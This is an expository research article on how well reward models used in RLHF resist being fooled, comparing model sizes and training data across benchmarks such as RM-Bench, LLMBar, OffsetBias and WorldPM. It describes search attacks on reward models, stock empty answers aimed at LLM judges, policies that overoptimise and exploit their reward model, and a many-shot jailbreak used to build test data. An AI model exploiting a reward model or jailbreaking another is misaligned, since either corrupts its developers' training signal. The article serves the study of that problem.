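# Adversarial robustness of language-model reward models at different scales

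## Reward models, ways of fooling them, and the meanings of scale

A reward model is a neural network that scores how good an answer to a prompt is. Developers use reward models to train chatbots. Training involves far more answers than people could rate, so raters compare a limited number of answers in advance, the reward model learns from those comparisons, and training then uses its scores in place of human ratings. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

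Reward models make mistakes, and adversarial robustness concerns the ones that appear when a person or an automatic procedure searches for bad answers with high scores. A robust reward model still scores the better answer higher under such a search. Published results conflict on whether larger reward models do this more reliably than small ones, in good part because different papers use "fooled" and "larger" to mean different things.

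### From comparisons to a score

Developers build a scalar reward model from a language model pretrained on a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, its hidden state, and a final layer turns the hidden state into a probability for each possible next token. Developers replace that layer with one that outputs a single number, the score. In the standard design, as described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the new layer uses the hidden state at the last token, after the network has processed the prompt and the whole answer. The score is a weighted sum, r = w · h, where h is the hidden state and w is the new layer's weights. These weights are a tiny part of the model. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) lists eight released reward models, in which w ranges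 from 1,024 numbers in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers) to 6,144 in the largest (20 billion).

The training data are pairs. For each prompt, a rater has marked one response as chosen and another as rejected. To connect scores with choices, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(response 1 beats response 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

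The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the reward model gives one response 2.0 and the other 1.0. The gap is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the model puts the chance that a rater would choose the higher-scoring response at 73%. Training then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss:

Loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the rater chose the response that scored 2.0, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the rater chose the other one, the loss is about 1.31. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on training policies, points out that equal scores give a loss of log 2, about 0.693. If the chosen response scores 3.0 higher than the other, the loss is about 0.05. The size of a pair's push on the scores is one minus the probability the model gave to the rater's choice, which is 0.73 for the misranked pair, 0.27 for the correctly ranked one, and 0.05 for the pair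 with the 3.0 gap. So training changes the scores most for pairs the model gets wrong and very little for pairs it already separates well.

The predicted preference depends only on the gap between two scores, so 102.0 and 101.0 give the same 73% as any other pair one point apart. Raw scores from different reward models therefore can't be compared, which is why most robustness tests use rankings. Developers usually make only one pass through the training pairs because repeated passes lead to overfitting. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports this even for a reward model built on a 72-billion-parameter base, which did worse with longer schedules than with a single pass. A reward model can still be inaccurate on its own training pairs. The small one in *OR Else*, which has a frozen one-billion-parameter base and a trainable head, ranks 60–61% of its 8,000 training pairs correctly, compared with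 50% for random guessing.

A generative reward model keeps the original output layer and writes out its judgment. The user gives an ordinary language model the prompt, instructions for judging, and either two answers to compare or one to mark as correct or incorrect. The model then writes a verdict, often after an explanation. Many papers call this an LLM judge. An attacker can use a scalar score to tell whether an edit helped, because the score moves a little with almost every edit, whereas a written verdict mostly stays the same until it flips. However, the answer appears in the same text as the judge's instructions, and text in the answer can disturb the verdict in ways that have no equivalent when comparing two scores.

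### What the score is for

In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. In *WorldPM*, for example, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) had a seven-billion-parameter model write 256 answers to each test prompt and used their reward models to choose among them.

In reinforcement learning, the score is used to train the language model itself, which is called the "policy". The policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This process repeats over many batches. To limit how far the policy drifts from the starting model, developers normally subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between the two models' output probabilities.

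Both uses favor answers with high scores, whatever the reason for the score. If 255 answers are scored fairly and one bad answer gets an inflated score higher than all the others, best-of-256 sampling returns the bad answer.

### Five tests of robustness

Researchers have tried to fool reward models in at least five ways, which differ in who supplies the misleading text and how much that supplier learns from the reward model.

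| Test | Where the text comes from | Feedback from the reward model | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed adversarial pairs | Benchmark authors prepare a rejected response that looks better than it is | None | Accuracy, or Bradley-Terry loss, on the pairs |
| Near-duplicate pairs | Benchmark authors pair two almost identical responses, one of them wrong | None | Accuracy or loss on the pairs |
| Search attack | A program edits a text again and again | The score after every edit, sometimes also the gradients | Attack success rate and steps needed |
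| Fixed phrases against generative reward models | One empty or stock answer, reused for every question | None during the test | False positive rate |
| Policy trained on the score | The language model in training | The score of every answer, throughout training | True quality as the score rises |

In the legal portion of the benchmark in *HARVE*, for example, lawyers prepared correct answers, a language model rewrote each into a flawed one of nearly the same length, and law students reviewed the resulting adversarial pairs. In one pair, a tenant asks about defences against eviction. The flawed answer gives much the same advice in the same register but adds a citation to a court case as unsupported authority. Accuracy here is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. Some papers instead report the Bradley-Terry loss, which also depends on the size of the score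 difference. A pair misranked by 0.1 and a pair misranked by 3.0 count the same for accuracy, but their losses are about 0.74 and 3.05.

The two answers in near-duplicate pairs differ even less, though there is no sharp border between these and ordinary adversarial pairs. Some of the legal rewrites change only which party bears the burden of proof, leaving the legal standard, citations and outcome intact. Six of the eight reward models ranked all of these pairs correctly, but the same six scored only 57–79% on rewrites that dropped one element of a legal test. Both are small changes that make the answer wrong, yet good results on one did not carry over to the other, even within the same benchmark.

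A search attack works on one text at a time. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, start from a rejected response and keep a pool of 16 versions. At each step, the program makes 16 variants of every version by swapping letters or replacing words, scores all 256, and keeps the best 16. The attack succeeds if a version outscores the chosen response within 512 steps, which allows about 131,000 scored candidates per attack. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed, and the average number of steps measures how much searching the attacks took. Both depend on the search budget, since a model can appear robust only because the search stopped early.

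Fixed phrases need no search. The tester submits the same contentless reply to every question and counts how often the judge marks it correct. A policy in training, by contrast, keeps optimising against the reward model, so Tamber and colleagues treat it as an adversary that adapts to the reward model. A rising score alone doesn't show whether the policy is improving or exploiting the reward model. Researchers need a separate measure of quality, such as human raters, an answer key or another model, to detect overoptimisation, where the score keeps climbing while true quality falls.

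A reward model can do well on one of these and badly on another because fixed pairs measure how often it errs on texts that someone thought of in advance, while the results of search and policy training depend on whether bad texts with high scores exist and how easily the procedure finds them. Suppose a reward model overrates one wrong answer in a hundred. On a fixed set of pairs, that looks like 99% accuracy. But if a search picks the highest-scoring of 256 wrong answers, the chance that at least one of them is overrated is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. This calculation treats the answers as independent, which variants of a single text are not, so the exact figure means little.

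In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report results for a family of scalar reward models of the same name from the company Skywork AI. They use RM-Bench, a benchmark of paired responses in chat, code, mathematics and safety that varies how attractive the style of the worse response is. The versions built on Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters score 76.3, 81.1 and 92.8. When Tamber and colleagues attacked the same three models with crude letter and word edits, the attacks succeeded in 86.0%, 57.3% and 84.0% of cases, so the largest model was barely more robust than the smallest. Ordinary accuracy can't explain this pattern, because Tamber and colleagues had first removed every prompt on which any model under test already scored a rejected response above the chosen one.

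Conversely, a reward model that correctly gives scrambled text a low score could presumably still fail to penalize a false date in a fluent paragraph. A policy mostly produces fluent text, and it can drift towards flattery or padding that a letter-swapping program would never produce.

### What "larger" can mean

Size usually means the number of parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) puts the usual range for reward models at 350 million to 70 billion. Papers also use "scale" for the number of comparisons in the training data, which ranges from about 7,000 pairs in a small expert-annotated set to 15 million in *WorldPM* and 26 million for Skywork-Reward-V2. Reward models also differ in the quality of the pretrained language model they are built on, which can vary a great deal at the same parameter count.

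The Skywork results allow a rough comparison of parameter count, base model and training data, again on RM-Bench. With the 26 million pairs held fixed, going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters within the Qwen3 family raises the score from 74.4 to 82.6, a gain of about 8 points. Switching the base from Qwen3 to Llama-3.1, with the same pairs and 8 billion parameters, adds another 10 points, for a score of 92.8. An older Skywork reward model on that same Llama-3.1 base, from before the 26 million pairs existed, scores 64.7, so the new training data added 28 points. A reward model with 340 billion parameters from another developer scores 69.5, below the 0.6-billion one. These are the developers' measurements of their own models, and the ratio between the gains may not hold elsewhere, but the results show that comparing reward models by parameter count alone can be badly misleading.

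The number of comparisons is an unreliable measure of scale, because their source and quality also affect the result. Wang and colleagues trained the same seven-billion-parameter base model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three public forums. It scored 72.5 on RM-Bench with pairs from StackExchange, 60.7 with Reddit and 60.9 with Quora. In an early round of the Skywork work, Liu and colleagues added 12 million unchecked pairs and saw no improvement, whereas about 290,000 curated pairs were enough to outperform the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

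On the *HARVE* benchmark, the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model ranks 79.9% of pairs correctly, behind Skywork models with 3 billion (82.8%) and 8 billion (84.1%) parameters. Liu, Bo and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not solve the problem, which is a fair warning to anyone choosing a reward model off the shelf. But the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the three models have different bases and different training data. Within the InternLM2 family, the 20-billion model beats the 1.8-billion model, which scores 70.0%. Two 3-billion-parameter models built on the same base, Llama-3.2, score almost 9 points apart. On the hard portion of RM-Bench, the 20-billion model instead beats the 8-billion model, 62.7% to 54.7%.

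A clean test of scale varies only one thing at a time. Wang and colleagues come close. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on comparisons from one source, using the same training settings, and the loss on adversarial pairs fell with both model size and amount of data. Even the Skywork series on Llama bases varies more than size, since its 1- and 3-billion-parameter models are built on Llama-3.2 and its 8-billion-parameter model on Llama-3.1.

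### The argument for size

The argument for expecting larger reward models to be more robust is that they understand text better, and that being fooled by a bad answer means failing to understand it.

The premise about understanding has decent support, at least in the sense that larger reward models usually generalise better, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*. Wang and colleagues make a similar suggestion about data, that the weaknesses of reward models may come from too little training. They also observed something like this in their own model, which learned to favour length first. Early in training, it was right on 82% of pairs in which raters had chosen the longer response, but on only 57% of those in which they had chosen the shorter. With more data, the second figure rose and the first held steady.

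The premise that being fooled is a failure of understanding is much weaker, because some of the error comes from the labels. Raters prefer longer answers, though less strongly than the reward models of Wang and colleagues did, and a model that learns the raters' choices perfectly will learn that preference too. More capacity brings a model's scores closer to the raters' judgments, which helps only where the raters were right.

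Some of the error comes from the last layer. Liu, Bo and colleagues edited only w, the weights that turn each reward model's hidden state into a score. They removed the component of w that lined up with known kinds of misleading answer. On held-out pairs of the kinds they targeted, accuracy rose by 21 points on average, and from 73% to 88% for the 20-billion-parameter model. The hidden states had not changed, so they must already have carried the information needed to tell the good answers from the bad. If "understanding" means what the network represents, these models understood the difference even when they scored the wrong answer higher.

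The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the responses in the training pairs. A reward model also scores the scrambled strings that a search attack produces, but no rater ever compared those strings with anything, and a larger network does not by itself supply the missing comparisons. The argument is therefore most plausible for fluent answers containing a mistake that takes knowledge to spot, and least plausible for strings that no reader would take for an answer.

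## Subtly wrong and off-topic answers

Larger reward models show the most promise against fluent answers that contain a factual error or miss the question. In *WorldPM*, Wang and colleagues report a falling loss on three sets of adversarial pairs containing such answers. How strongly this result supports a benefit from size depends on where the pairs came from and what a falling loss measures.

### Where the pairs come from

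Older benchmarks often took the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could pick the right answer just by recognising the strong model's style. To rule this out, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had a single model, GPT-4o, write both answers in *RM-Bench*. For the chat portion, they collected correct answers to 519 prompts that call for factual knowledge. They then got GPT-4o to corrupt its own answers through many-shot jailbreaking, which means filling the prompt with examples of a behaviour the model normally avoids until it continues the pattern. The prompt held 23 examples of true sentences with one error added, such as the claim that the Amazon rainforest extends into Mexico. Human annotators checked that the chosen answer was accurate and that the rejected one contained the error, and dropped the prompt if either check failed.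 The paper's text gives 183 surviving prompts, but its table of statistics gives 129, which also fits the accuracies that Wang and colleagues report.

In one pair, the user asks what happened to Schrödinger's cat. The chosen answer explains that the cat illustrates quantum superposition and is both alive and dead until someone observes it. The rejected answer is identical except that "entanglement" replaces "superposition". A reward model with 8 billion parameters gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66, well above the correct answer's.

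LLMBar tests attention to the instruction more than factual knowledge. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) built it in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* to test generative reward models, with 100 ordinary pairs and 319 adversarial ones. For the largest adversarial group, they matched each instruction from a public dataset with a similar but different instruction from the same dataset. The chosen response is a weak language model's answer to the original instruction, and the rejected response is a more polished answer to the similar one. One instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with side 4. The chosen answer is just "96", which the researchers corrected by hand from the weak model's 144. The rejected answer explains in full sentences how to calculate the surface area of a cube and ends with the formula 6s², but it never gives the number. In the smaller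 groups, GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction or directly wrote a plausible but unhelpful answer, or the researchers constructed the pair themselves.

Zeng and colleagues then removed the easy pairs. They had four ChatGPT-based judges compare the answers in each pair in both orders, and discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. They checked the remaining pairs by hand. In a sample of 60 adversarial pairs, two authors who had not worked on the set agreed on 57, so the labels are much less subjective than those of most preference data. Reward-model papers mostly use these pairs through RewardBench, a general benchmark whose 456-pair Chat Hard portion comes mainly from LLMBar.

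The third set, OffsetBias, began as training data. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) had noticed that judges prefer long, detailed and confident answers even when they are wrong, and wanted counterexamples to train on. They made 8,504 pairs in two ways. For 3,062 of them, GPT-4 wrote a variant of an instruction and then answered the variant, which gave a good answer to the wrong question. For the other 5,442, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer with a prescribed flaw, such as a false fact, a missing part or irrelevant material. In the example included in the prompt for false facts, the assistant is asked to describe a type of bird and gives an accurate-sounding description of the kookaburra, but calls it native to Korea. The chosen answer in such a pair is the reference answer from the original dataset. Park and colleagues discarded pairs that two existing judges both got right, as well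 as pairs whose bad answer wasn't actually bad. These two filters removed about 60% of what they had generated.

The three sets overlap. Park and colleagues adapted their off-topic method from LLMBar, and their prompt for flawed answers opens with nearly the same words as LLMBar's. In both LLMBar and OffsetBias, the rejected answer usually comes from a better writer than the chosen answer does, and GPT-4 wrote almost nine in ten of the rejected answers in OffsetBias. A reward model that gave less weight to polish would improve on both sets, so gains on one do not independently confirm gains on the other.

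### Training on forum votes

Wang and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, tested whether reward models follow scaling laws like those of language models, whose loss falls predictably as parameters and data grow. Paid raters can't supply enough comparisons for such a test, so they used votes from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For each question they drew two replies with different net votes, counting the asker's acceptance as one extra upvote, and labelled the reply with more votes as chosen. For example, a beginner's question about where to find freelance web work got two sensible replies, with 11 and 8 votes. Models trained on pairs one or two votes apart did about as well overall as models trained on pairs at least 11 votes apart.

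Votes on StackExchange replies gave about 15 million pairs, or some 30 billion tokens. Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on one pass through these pairs, with 10,000 pairs per update. They call the resulting reward models WorldPM. During training, they measured the Bradley-Terry loss on a range of test sets. Nobody had planted errors in the StackExchange replies, so anything the models learned about adversarial pairs had to transfer from ordinary votes.

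On RM-Bench chat, LLMBar (through Chat Hard) and OffsetBias, the loss followed a power law in the amount of training data, and it did so at all three sizes. A power law has the form

Loss = a · D^(−b)

where D is the number of training pairs and a and b are constants. Each doubling of the data then cuts the loss by the same percentage. If b were 0.1, for instance, a doubling would cut it by about 7%, and halving the loss would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times as much data. So improvement is steady but gets expensive. On test sets of subjective preferences, by contrast, the loss soon levelled off or even rose at every size. On code and mathematics, only the largest model improved across the board.

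Based on these curves, Wang and colleagues suggest that reward models fail on adversarial pairs because they are trained on too little data. They also report that the training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs, with a brief spike in the gradients, and suggest that the model had learned a more general representation of preferences. That is possible, but a drop in training loss is weak evidence for it.

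### Why loss can fall without fewer mistakes

Because the Bradley-Terry loss also counts the size of each score gap, it can change while accuracy stays the same. Take four imaginary reward models that each rank 80 of 100 pairs correctly:

| Model | Score gap on the 80 correct pairs | Score gap on the 20 misranked pairs | Accuracy | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −0.2 | 80% | 0.64 |
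| B | 1.0 | −1.0 | 80% | 0.51 |
| C | 3.0 | −0.5 | 80% | 0.23 |
| D | 3.0 | −3.0 | 80% | 0.65 |

Model B is model A with every score multiplied by five. Its loss is a fifth lower, but it would choose the same answer as A in best-of-N selection. The change would often make no difference in reinforcement learning either. Wang and colleagues use GRPO, which subtracts the average score of a group of answers from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, so a constant factor cancels out.

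Model C is better than B in a more useful sense, because it separates the easy pairs clearly and is only slightly wrong on the hard ones. A good answer that is a little better than the chosen one might outscore the bad answer. But C still prefers the bad answer in 20 pairs, even though its loss is less than half of B's. Model D has the same accuracy as C, but it is so confident, including where it is wrong, that its loss is back at A's level.

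The falling loss curves are therefore good evidence that the scores improve in some way with scale, but they don't measure how many pairs are misranked. Some of WorldPM's improvement is certainly in its rankings, since Wang and colleagues report accuracy of around 90% on RM-Bench chat and OffsetBias before any further training, far above chance. We would need accuracy figures to tell how much of the later fall in loss came with fewer misranked pairs.

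### Accuracy at 7 and 72 billion parameters

The paper's most detailed accuracy figures are for a different group of models. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of both plain Qwen2.5 and WorldPM on three public datasets: HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (about 100,000), and a collection from RLHFlow (about 800,000). The runs from plain Qwen2.5 give a fairly clean comparison between the two sizes, since both learned from the same pairs.

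| Test set | Fine-tuning data | Raw accuracy, 7B → 72B | After style control, 7B → 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench chat | HelpSteer2 | 51.9 → 77.5 | 78.3 → 81.0 |
| RM-Bench chat | UltraFeedback | 57.4 → 70.9 | 80.2 → 80.2 |
| RM-Bench chat | RLHFlow | 57.0 → 77.1 | 82.2 → 85.7 |
| RewardBench Chat Hard | HelpSteer2 | 62.5 → 69.4 | 81.3 → 84.9 |
| RewardBench Chat Hard | UltraFeedback | 61.5 → 75.7 | 77.5 → 84.5 |
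| RewardBench Chat Hard | RLHFlow | 66.0 → 74.1 | 81.5 → 84.2 |
| OffsetBias | HelpSteer2 | 63.8 → 76.3 | 78.9 → 83.1 |
| OffsetBias | UltraFeedback | 73.0 → 84.5 | 81.7 → 87.3 |
| OffsetBias | RLHFlow | 73.5 → 83.2 | 83.4 → 87.9 |

The larger model has higher raw accuracy in all nine comparisons, by 7 to 26 points, but after style control the gain is only 0 to 7 points. Wang and colleagues print the style-controlled figures in the main text and the raw ones in an appendix, so a reader of the main tables alone would conclude that a tenfold increase in size improves accuracy very little.

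Style control is an adjustment to the scores. For each pair, Wang and colleagues take D, the gap between the two scores, and Z, a list of the differences in four features of style: length and the number of lists, headings and bold passages. They combine them into an adjusted gap,

R = α · D + β · Z

and choose the weights α and β that best fit the correct labels. The reward model gets credit for a pair if R favours the chosen answer.

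Fitting the weights helps a lot when style reveals which answer is right. Wang and colleagues use the RM-Bench answers in their original form, detailed and formatted, where wrong answers average 489 tokens and right ones 423. The fitted weights can therefore add a bonus for the shorter answer. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2 scores 51.9% by itself, close to guessing, and 78.3% with the fitted weights.

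A reward model in use gets no such adjustment, because fitting it requires knowing the right answers. The raw figures are therefore the relevant ones for judging whether a reward model can be fooled, and on these sets the larger model clearly scores higher. The style-controlled figures are more useful as a hint about where the gain comes from. Once length and formatting are adjusted for, most of the larger model's advantage disappears. It seems to do better largely because it is less likely to favour a wrong answer for being long and well formatted, and only to a smaller extent because it catches more errors. This fits the finding that WorldPM's choices depended less on length as model size and data grew. However, the adjustment may also correct for mistakes that the larger model already avoided through better understanding, in which case the 0 to 7 points understate the benefit of size.

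Some of the small differences could also be due to chance. RM-Bench chat has only 129 pairs, so the style-controlled gain from 78.3% to 81.0% amounts to three or four pairs. The raw gains on the same set amount to between 17 and 33 pairs, which is hard to attribute to chance.

Even at 72 billion parameters, the fine-tuned models misjudge 16–31% of the pairs before style control and 12–20% after it. Wrong labels probably account for only a minority of these errors, at least on LLMBar, where the human experts agreed on 95% of the adversarial pairs they checked.

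### More comparisons, or different ones

The runs that start from WorldPM can test the proposed explanation. If reward models fail on these pairs because they have seen too few comparisons, 15 million extra comparisons should help.

At 7 billion parameters, adding WorldPM's comparisons raises raw accuracy in all nine cases. The gain is 12 to 19 points with the small HelpSteer2 fine-tuning set and 4 to 10 points with the two larger datasets. A large supply of comparisons can make up for a tenfold difference in size. On OffsetBias, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model with WorldPM and HelpSteer2 scores 82.4%, while the 72-billion-parameter model with only HelpSteer2 scores 76.3%.

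At 72 billion parameters, WorldPM adds about 10 points on Chat Hard and OffsetBias when used with HelpSteer2, but lowers the RM-Bench chat score by 1.5. With UltraFeedback or RLHFlow, which each have at least 100,000 ordinary comparisons, first training on WorldPM's 15 million comparisons makes little difference, changing scores on all three sets by between −1.6 and +2.0 points.

The large model's remaining errors may still reflect its fine-tuning data. WorldPM scored around 90% on RM-Bench chat and OffsetBias before fine-tuning, which lowered both scores. After fine-tuning on UltraFeedback, the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM model gets only 70.5% on RM-Bench chat, or 79.5% with style control. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning easily disrupts simple features and leaves the model close to what the fine-tuning dataset would have produced alone. If so, fine-tuning on 100,000 comparisons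 can undo much of what the model learned from the earlier 15 million.

Park and colleagues suggest why ordinary preference data might do this. In many such datasets GPT-4 wrote most of the preferred answers, which tend to be long, so a model trained on them learns to favour GPT-4's style. In OffsetBias, that style appears mostly in the rejected answers. The StackExchange replies are forum posts written for other users, so they are less likely to teach a model to favour GPT-4's style. Some of WorldPM's success on adversarial pairs may therefore come from what its comparisons reward, in which case adding 15 million comparisons of another kind would not produce the same gain. Equal numbers of Reddit or Quora pairs gave clearly worse reward models, which also suggests that the kind of comparison matters.

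Adding a small number of well-chosen training pairs can improve a reward model as much as making it larger. When Park and colleagues added the OffsetBias pairs to the training of an 8-billion-parameter reward model, its accuracy on Chat Hard rose from 65.1% to 80.7%. In Wang and colleagues' raw figures, going from 7 to 72 billion parameters adds 7 to 14 points on the same set. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of OffsetBias, because its off-topic pairs follow a method from LLMBar, so the model had trained on examples closely related to those in the test.

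### Other model families

WorldPM covers one family of base models at three sizes, and the accuracy comparison above covers two. Park and colleagues tested generative reward models from another family. They wrote or selected 80 test cases in which the wrong answer appeals to a particular bias, such as a preference for length, for concrete detail, or for familiar facts over what the user asked. With each case presented in both orders, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters chose correctly in 51.2% of trials, and Llama 3 with 70 billion in 75.0%. On the cases about length, the gain was larger, from 23.5% to 61.8%. The set is small, but as in the raw figures for Qwen2.5, the larger model did much better, in good part because length misled it less.

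On the same test, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters scored 35.6%, far below the Llama 3 model of equal size and below the one with 8 billion. A newer base made more difference than an almost ninefold increase in parameters. Zeng and colleagues found something similar on LLMBar, where even the best judge built on Falcon, with 180 billion parameters, scored barely above chance on the adversarial pairs. With one of the prompts, Falcon picked the same answer after the two were swapped only 12% of the time, so its choice depended mostly on which answer came first.

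Among released scalar reward models, size seems to help even less. On RM-Bench chat, averaged over all combinations of style, Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter reward model scores 71.2%, the same as another developer's 8-billion-parameter model. Two 70-billion-parameter models in the Tulu series score 58.2% and 59.7%. On Chat Hard, the 34-billion-parameter Starling model scores 57.2%, slightly behind a model with 7 billion parameters and well behind two others with 7 and 8 billion. Differences in base models and training data again make it hard to isolate the effect of size. Within the InternLM2 series, the 20-billion-parameter model scores 63.1% on RM-Bench chat, barely ahead of the 7-billion one at 61.7%. That is a smaller step in size than from 7 to 72 billion, but the gain is also much smaller than the Qwen2.5 results would suggest.

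### Whose weaknesses the pairs test

These figures all come from fixed pairs, and the choice of pairs favours some models over others. Zeng and colleagues kept the pairs on which judges built on ChatGPT mostly failed. With a plain prompt, ChatGPT then scored 32.0% on the adversarial part of LLMBar and GPT-4 scored 73.1%. GPT-4 was surely the better judge, but part of the gap is due to the filter. If they had filtered against GPT-4, it would also have scored near or below 50%.

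The filter picks up more than ChatGPT's quirks. Two scalar reward models that played no part in the filtering scored only 31.1% and 38.0% on the same adversarial pairs, so different models share at least some weaknesses. This makes the sets useful as tests, but it also means that they mainly test for weaknesses that language models shared in 2023 and 2024, when the pairs were collected.

Wang and colleagues tested their models on answers that other people had written to fool other judges, and did not look for weaknesses specific to their own models. A 72-billion-parameter reward model could handle most of those answers correctly and still have weaknesses of its own. The power laws in WorldPM are evidence that larger reward models trained on more votes do better on known kinds of misleading answer. They don't show how many unknown kinds remain or how hard it would be to find one.

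## Near-duplicate pairs that differ in correctness

On misleading chat answers, most of the 72-billion-parameter model's lead over the 7-billion-parameter model disappeared after adjusting for length and formatting. The two answers in a near-duplicate pair have nearly the same length, format and topic, so a reward model has to detect the error to improve on these pairs and can't do so just by giving less weight to length. If larger reward models understand text better, they should do better on these pairs.

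### A bug of one character

HumanEvalPack is a collection of programming problems that includes deliberately broken solutions. The function below is an invented example in the same manner. The prompt asks for the length of the longest run of equal values in a list of numbers, and this version is correct:

```python
def longest_run(values):
    best = 0
    current = 0
    previous = None
    for value in values:
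        if value == previous:
            current += 1
        else:
            current = 1
        best = max(best, current)
        previous = value
    return best
```

The buggy version has `current = 0` under `else` and is otherwise identical. It runs without an error message, and resetting a counter to zero looks natural. On the list 4, 4, 4, 7, the counter in the correct version goes 1, 2, 3, 1 and the function returns 3, while the counter in the buggy version goes 0, 1, 2, 0 and the function returns 2. The buggy result is one too low for every non-empty list.

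To rank the two versions, a reward model has to work out that the value that starts a new run is also its first member. In a scalar reward model, this conclusion must reach the hidden state at the last token, because the score gap is

r(correct) − r(buggy) = w · (h(correct) − h(buggy))

For a reward model to penalize the bug, the one changed character has to move the hidden state in a direction that lowers the score, but other differences move the hidden state too. If the bug lowers the score by 0.05 points and a tidy comment raises it by 0.3, the buggy version with a comment outscores the correct version without one.

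A scalar reward model does all this in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Unlike a generative reward model, it can't write down the counter's values along the way. Larger models usually have more layers and a larger hidden state, so it is reasonable to expect them to do better.

Ordinary language models seem to cope better with planted errors as they grow. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 language models the opening steps of solutions to school arithmetic problems and asked them to finish. In some openings they falsified an equation, for example by making nine groups of four players add up to 15 people. The false equations reduced small models' accuracy by 50–60% and larger models' accuracy by much less. Changes of unit, such as minutes to seconds, still reduced mid-sized models' accuracy by more than 5%. However, finishing a solution is a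 different task from scoring one, and the 13 models come from different families, some with undisclosed sizes.

### Code and mathematics in RM-Bench

For RM-Bench, Liu, Yao and colleagues used the problems from HumanEvalPack but not its broken solutions. They had GPT-4o answer each problem several times, ran unit tests on the programs, and paired one that passed with one that failed. For mathematics, they checked the answers against a key. They dropped any problem without both a right and a wrong answer. This left 228 of 984 programming problems, and they kept 529 mathematics pairs. The errors are therefore ones GPT-4o made on problems it also solved. The two answers in a pair are similar in style and length, but they can differ in many words because GPT-4o wrote them in separate attempts.

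The right and wrong answers are close in length. In their original form, the right programs average 664 tokens and the wrong ones 658, and in mathematics both average 720. Style control adds 26 points to the 7-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 model's score on RM-Bench chat but only 2 on code. It adds at most 4 in any of the fine-tuning runs on code or mathematics.

Other test sets are less well matched. For MBPP-Plus, a set of short Python problems, four language models each wrote both correct and incorrect programs. Wang and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku's correct programs tended to be shorter than its incorrect ones, with a correlation of −0.62 between length and correctness. A reward model could have scored well by preferring short programs, so they removed Haiku's pairs.

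The table gives raw accuracy on RM-Bench after fine-tuning, with and without the 15 million forum comparisons of WorldPM beforehand. Guessing would give 50%.

| Test set | Fine-tuning data | Without WorldPM, 7B → 72B | With WorldPM, 7B → 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | HelpSteer2 | 55.9 → 61.2 | 57.7 → 69.3 |
| Code | UltraFeedback | 57.0 → 65.8 | 62.1 → 68.6 |
| Code | RLHFlow | 61.4 → 71.9 | 67.8 → 72.8 |
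| Mathematics | HelpSteer2 | 69.1 → 70.0 | 74.1 → 76.8 |
| Mathematics | UltraFeedback | 70.2 → 71.6 | 73.4 → 77.3 |
| Mathematics | RLHFlow | 76.0 → 87.5 | 79.6 → 85.6 |

The larger model wins all twelve comparisons. On code it leads by 5 to 12 points, and style control changes the results very little. With HelpSteer2, the adjusted figures are 57.7% and 60.8% without WorldPM, and 61.0% and 69.3% with it. The larger model seems to detect more errors in code, since its advantage there can't come mainly from a weaker preference for length and formatting, as much of its advantage on chat answers did.

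It still misses many of them. The best result on code is 72.8%, and the worst, 55.9%, is hard to tell from guessing with only 228 pairs. Graduate-level science questions are harder still, and the 72-billion-parameter models without WorldPM get 58–62% on pairs from GPQA, a set of such questions. Developers with unit tests or an answer key can avoid the problem by checking answers directly. Wang and colleagues note that such checks have greatly reduced reliance on reward models for code and mathematics.

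In mathematics, model size has little effect with the two smaller fine-tuning sets. The tenfold increase in parameters adds about 1 point without WorldPM, or five to seven pairs out of 529. With the 800,000 comparisons from RLHFlow, it adds 11.5 points. Moving from HelpSteer2 to RLHFlow adds 7 points at 7 billion parameters and 17 at 72 billion. Model size apparently makes little difference without suitable comparisons. It is unclear whether their number or their content matters more, since the datasets differ in both.

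### Does the ability emerge?

Wang and colleagues also tracked the loss during WorldPM training on six test sets with objectively right answers, including RM-Bench mathematics and RM-Bench code (which the paper calls HumanEvalPack). The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none of them as the data grew. The 7-billion-parameter model improved weakly on MBPP-Plus and on IFEval, which tests instruction following, but its loss rose on GPQA and RM-Bench code. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six. Wang and colleagues call this emergence, the usual term for abilities that are absent in small models and appear in large ones.

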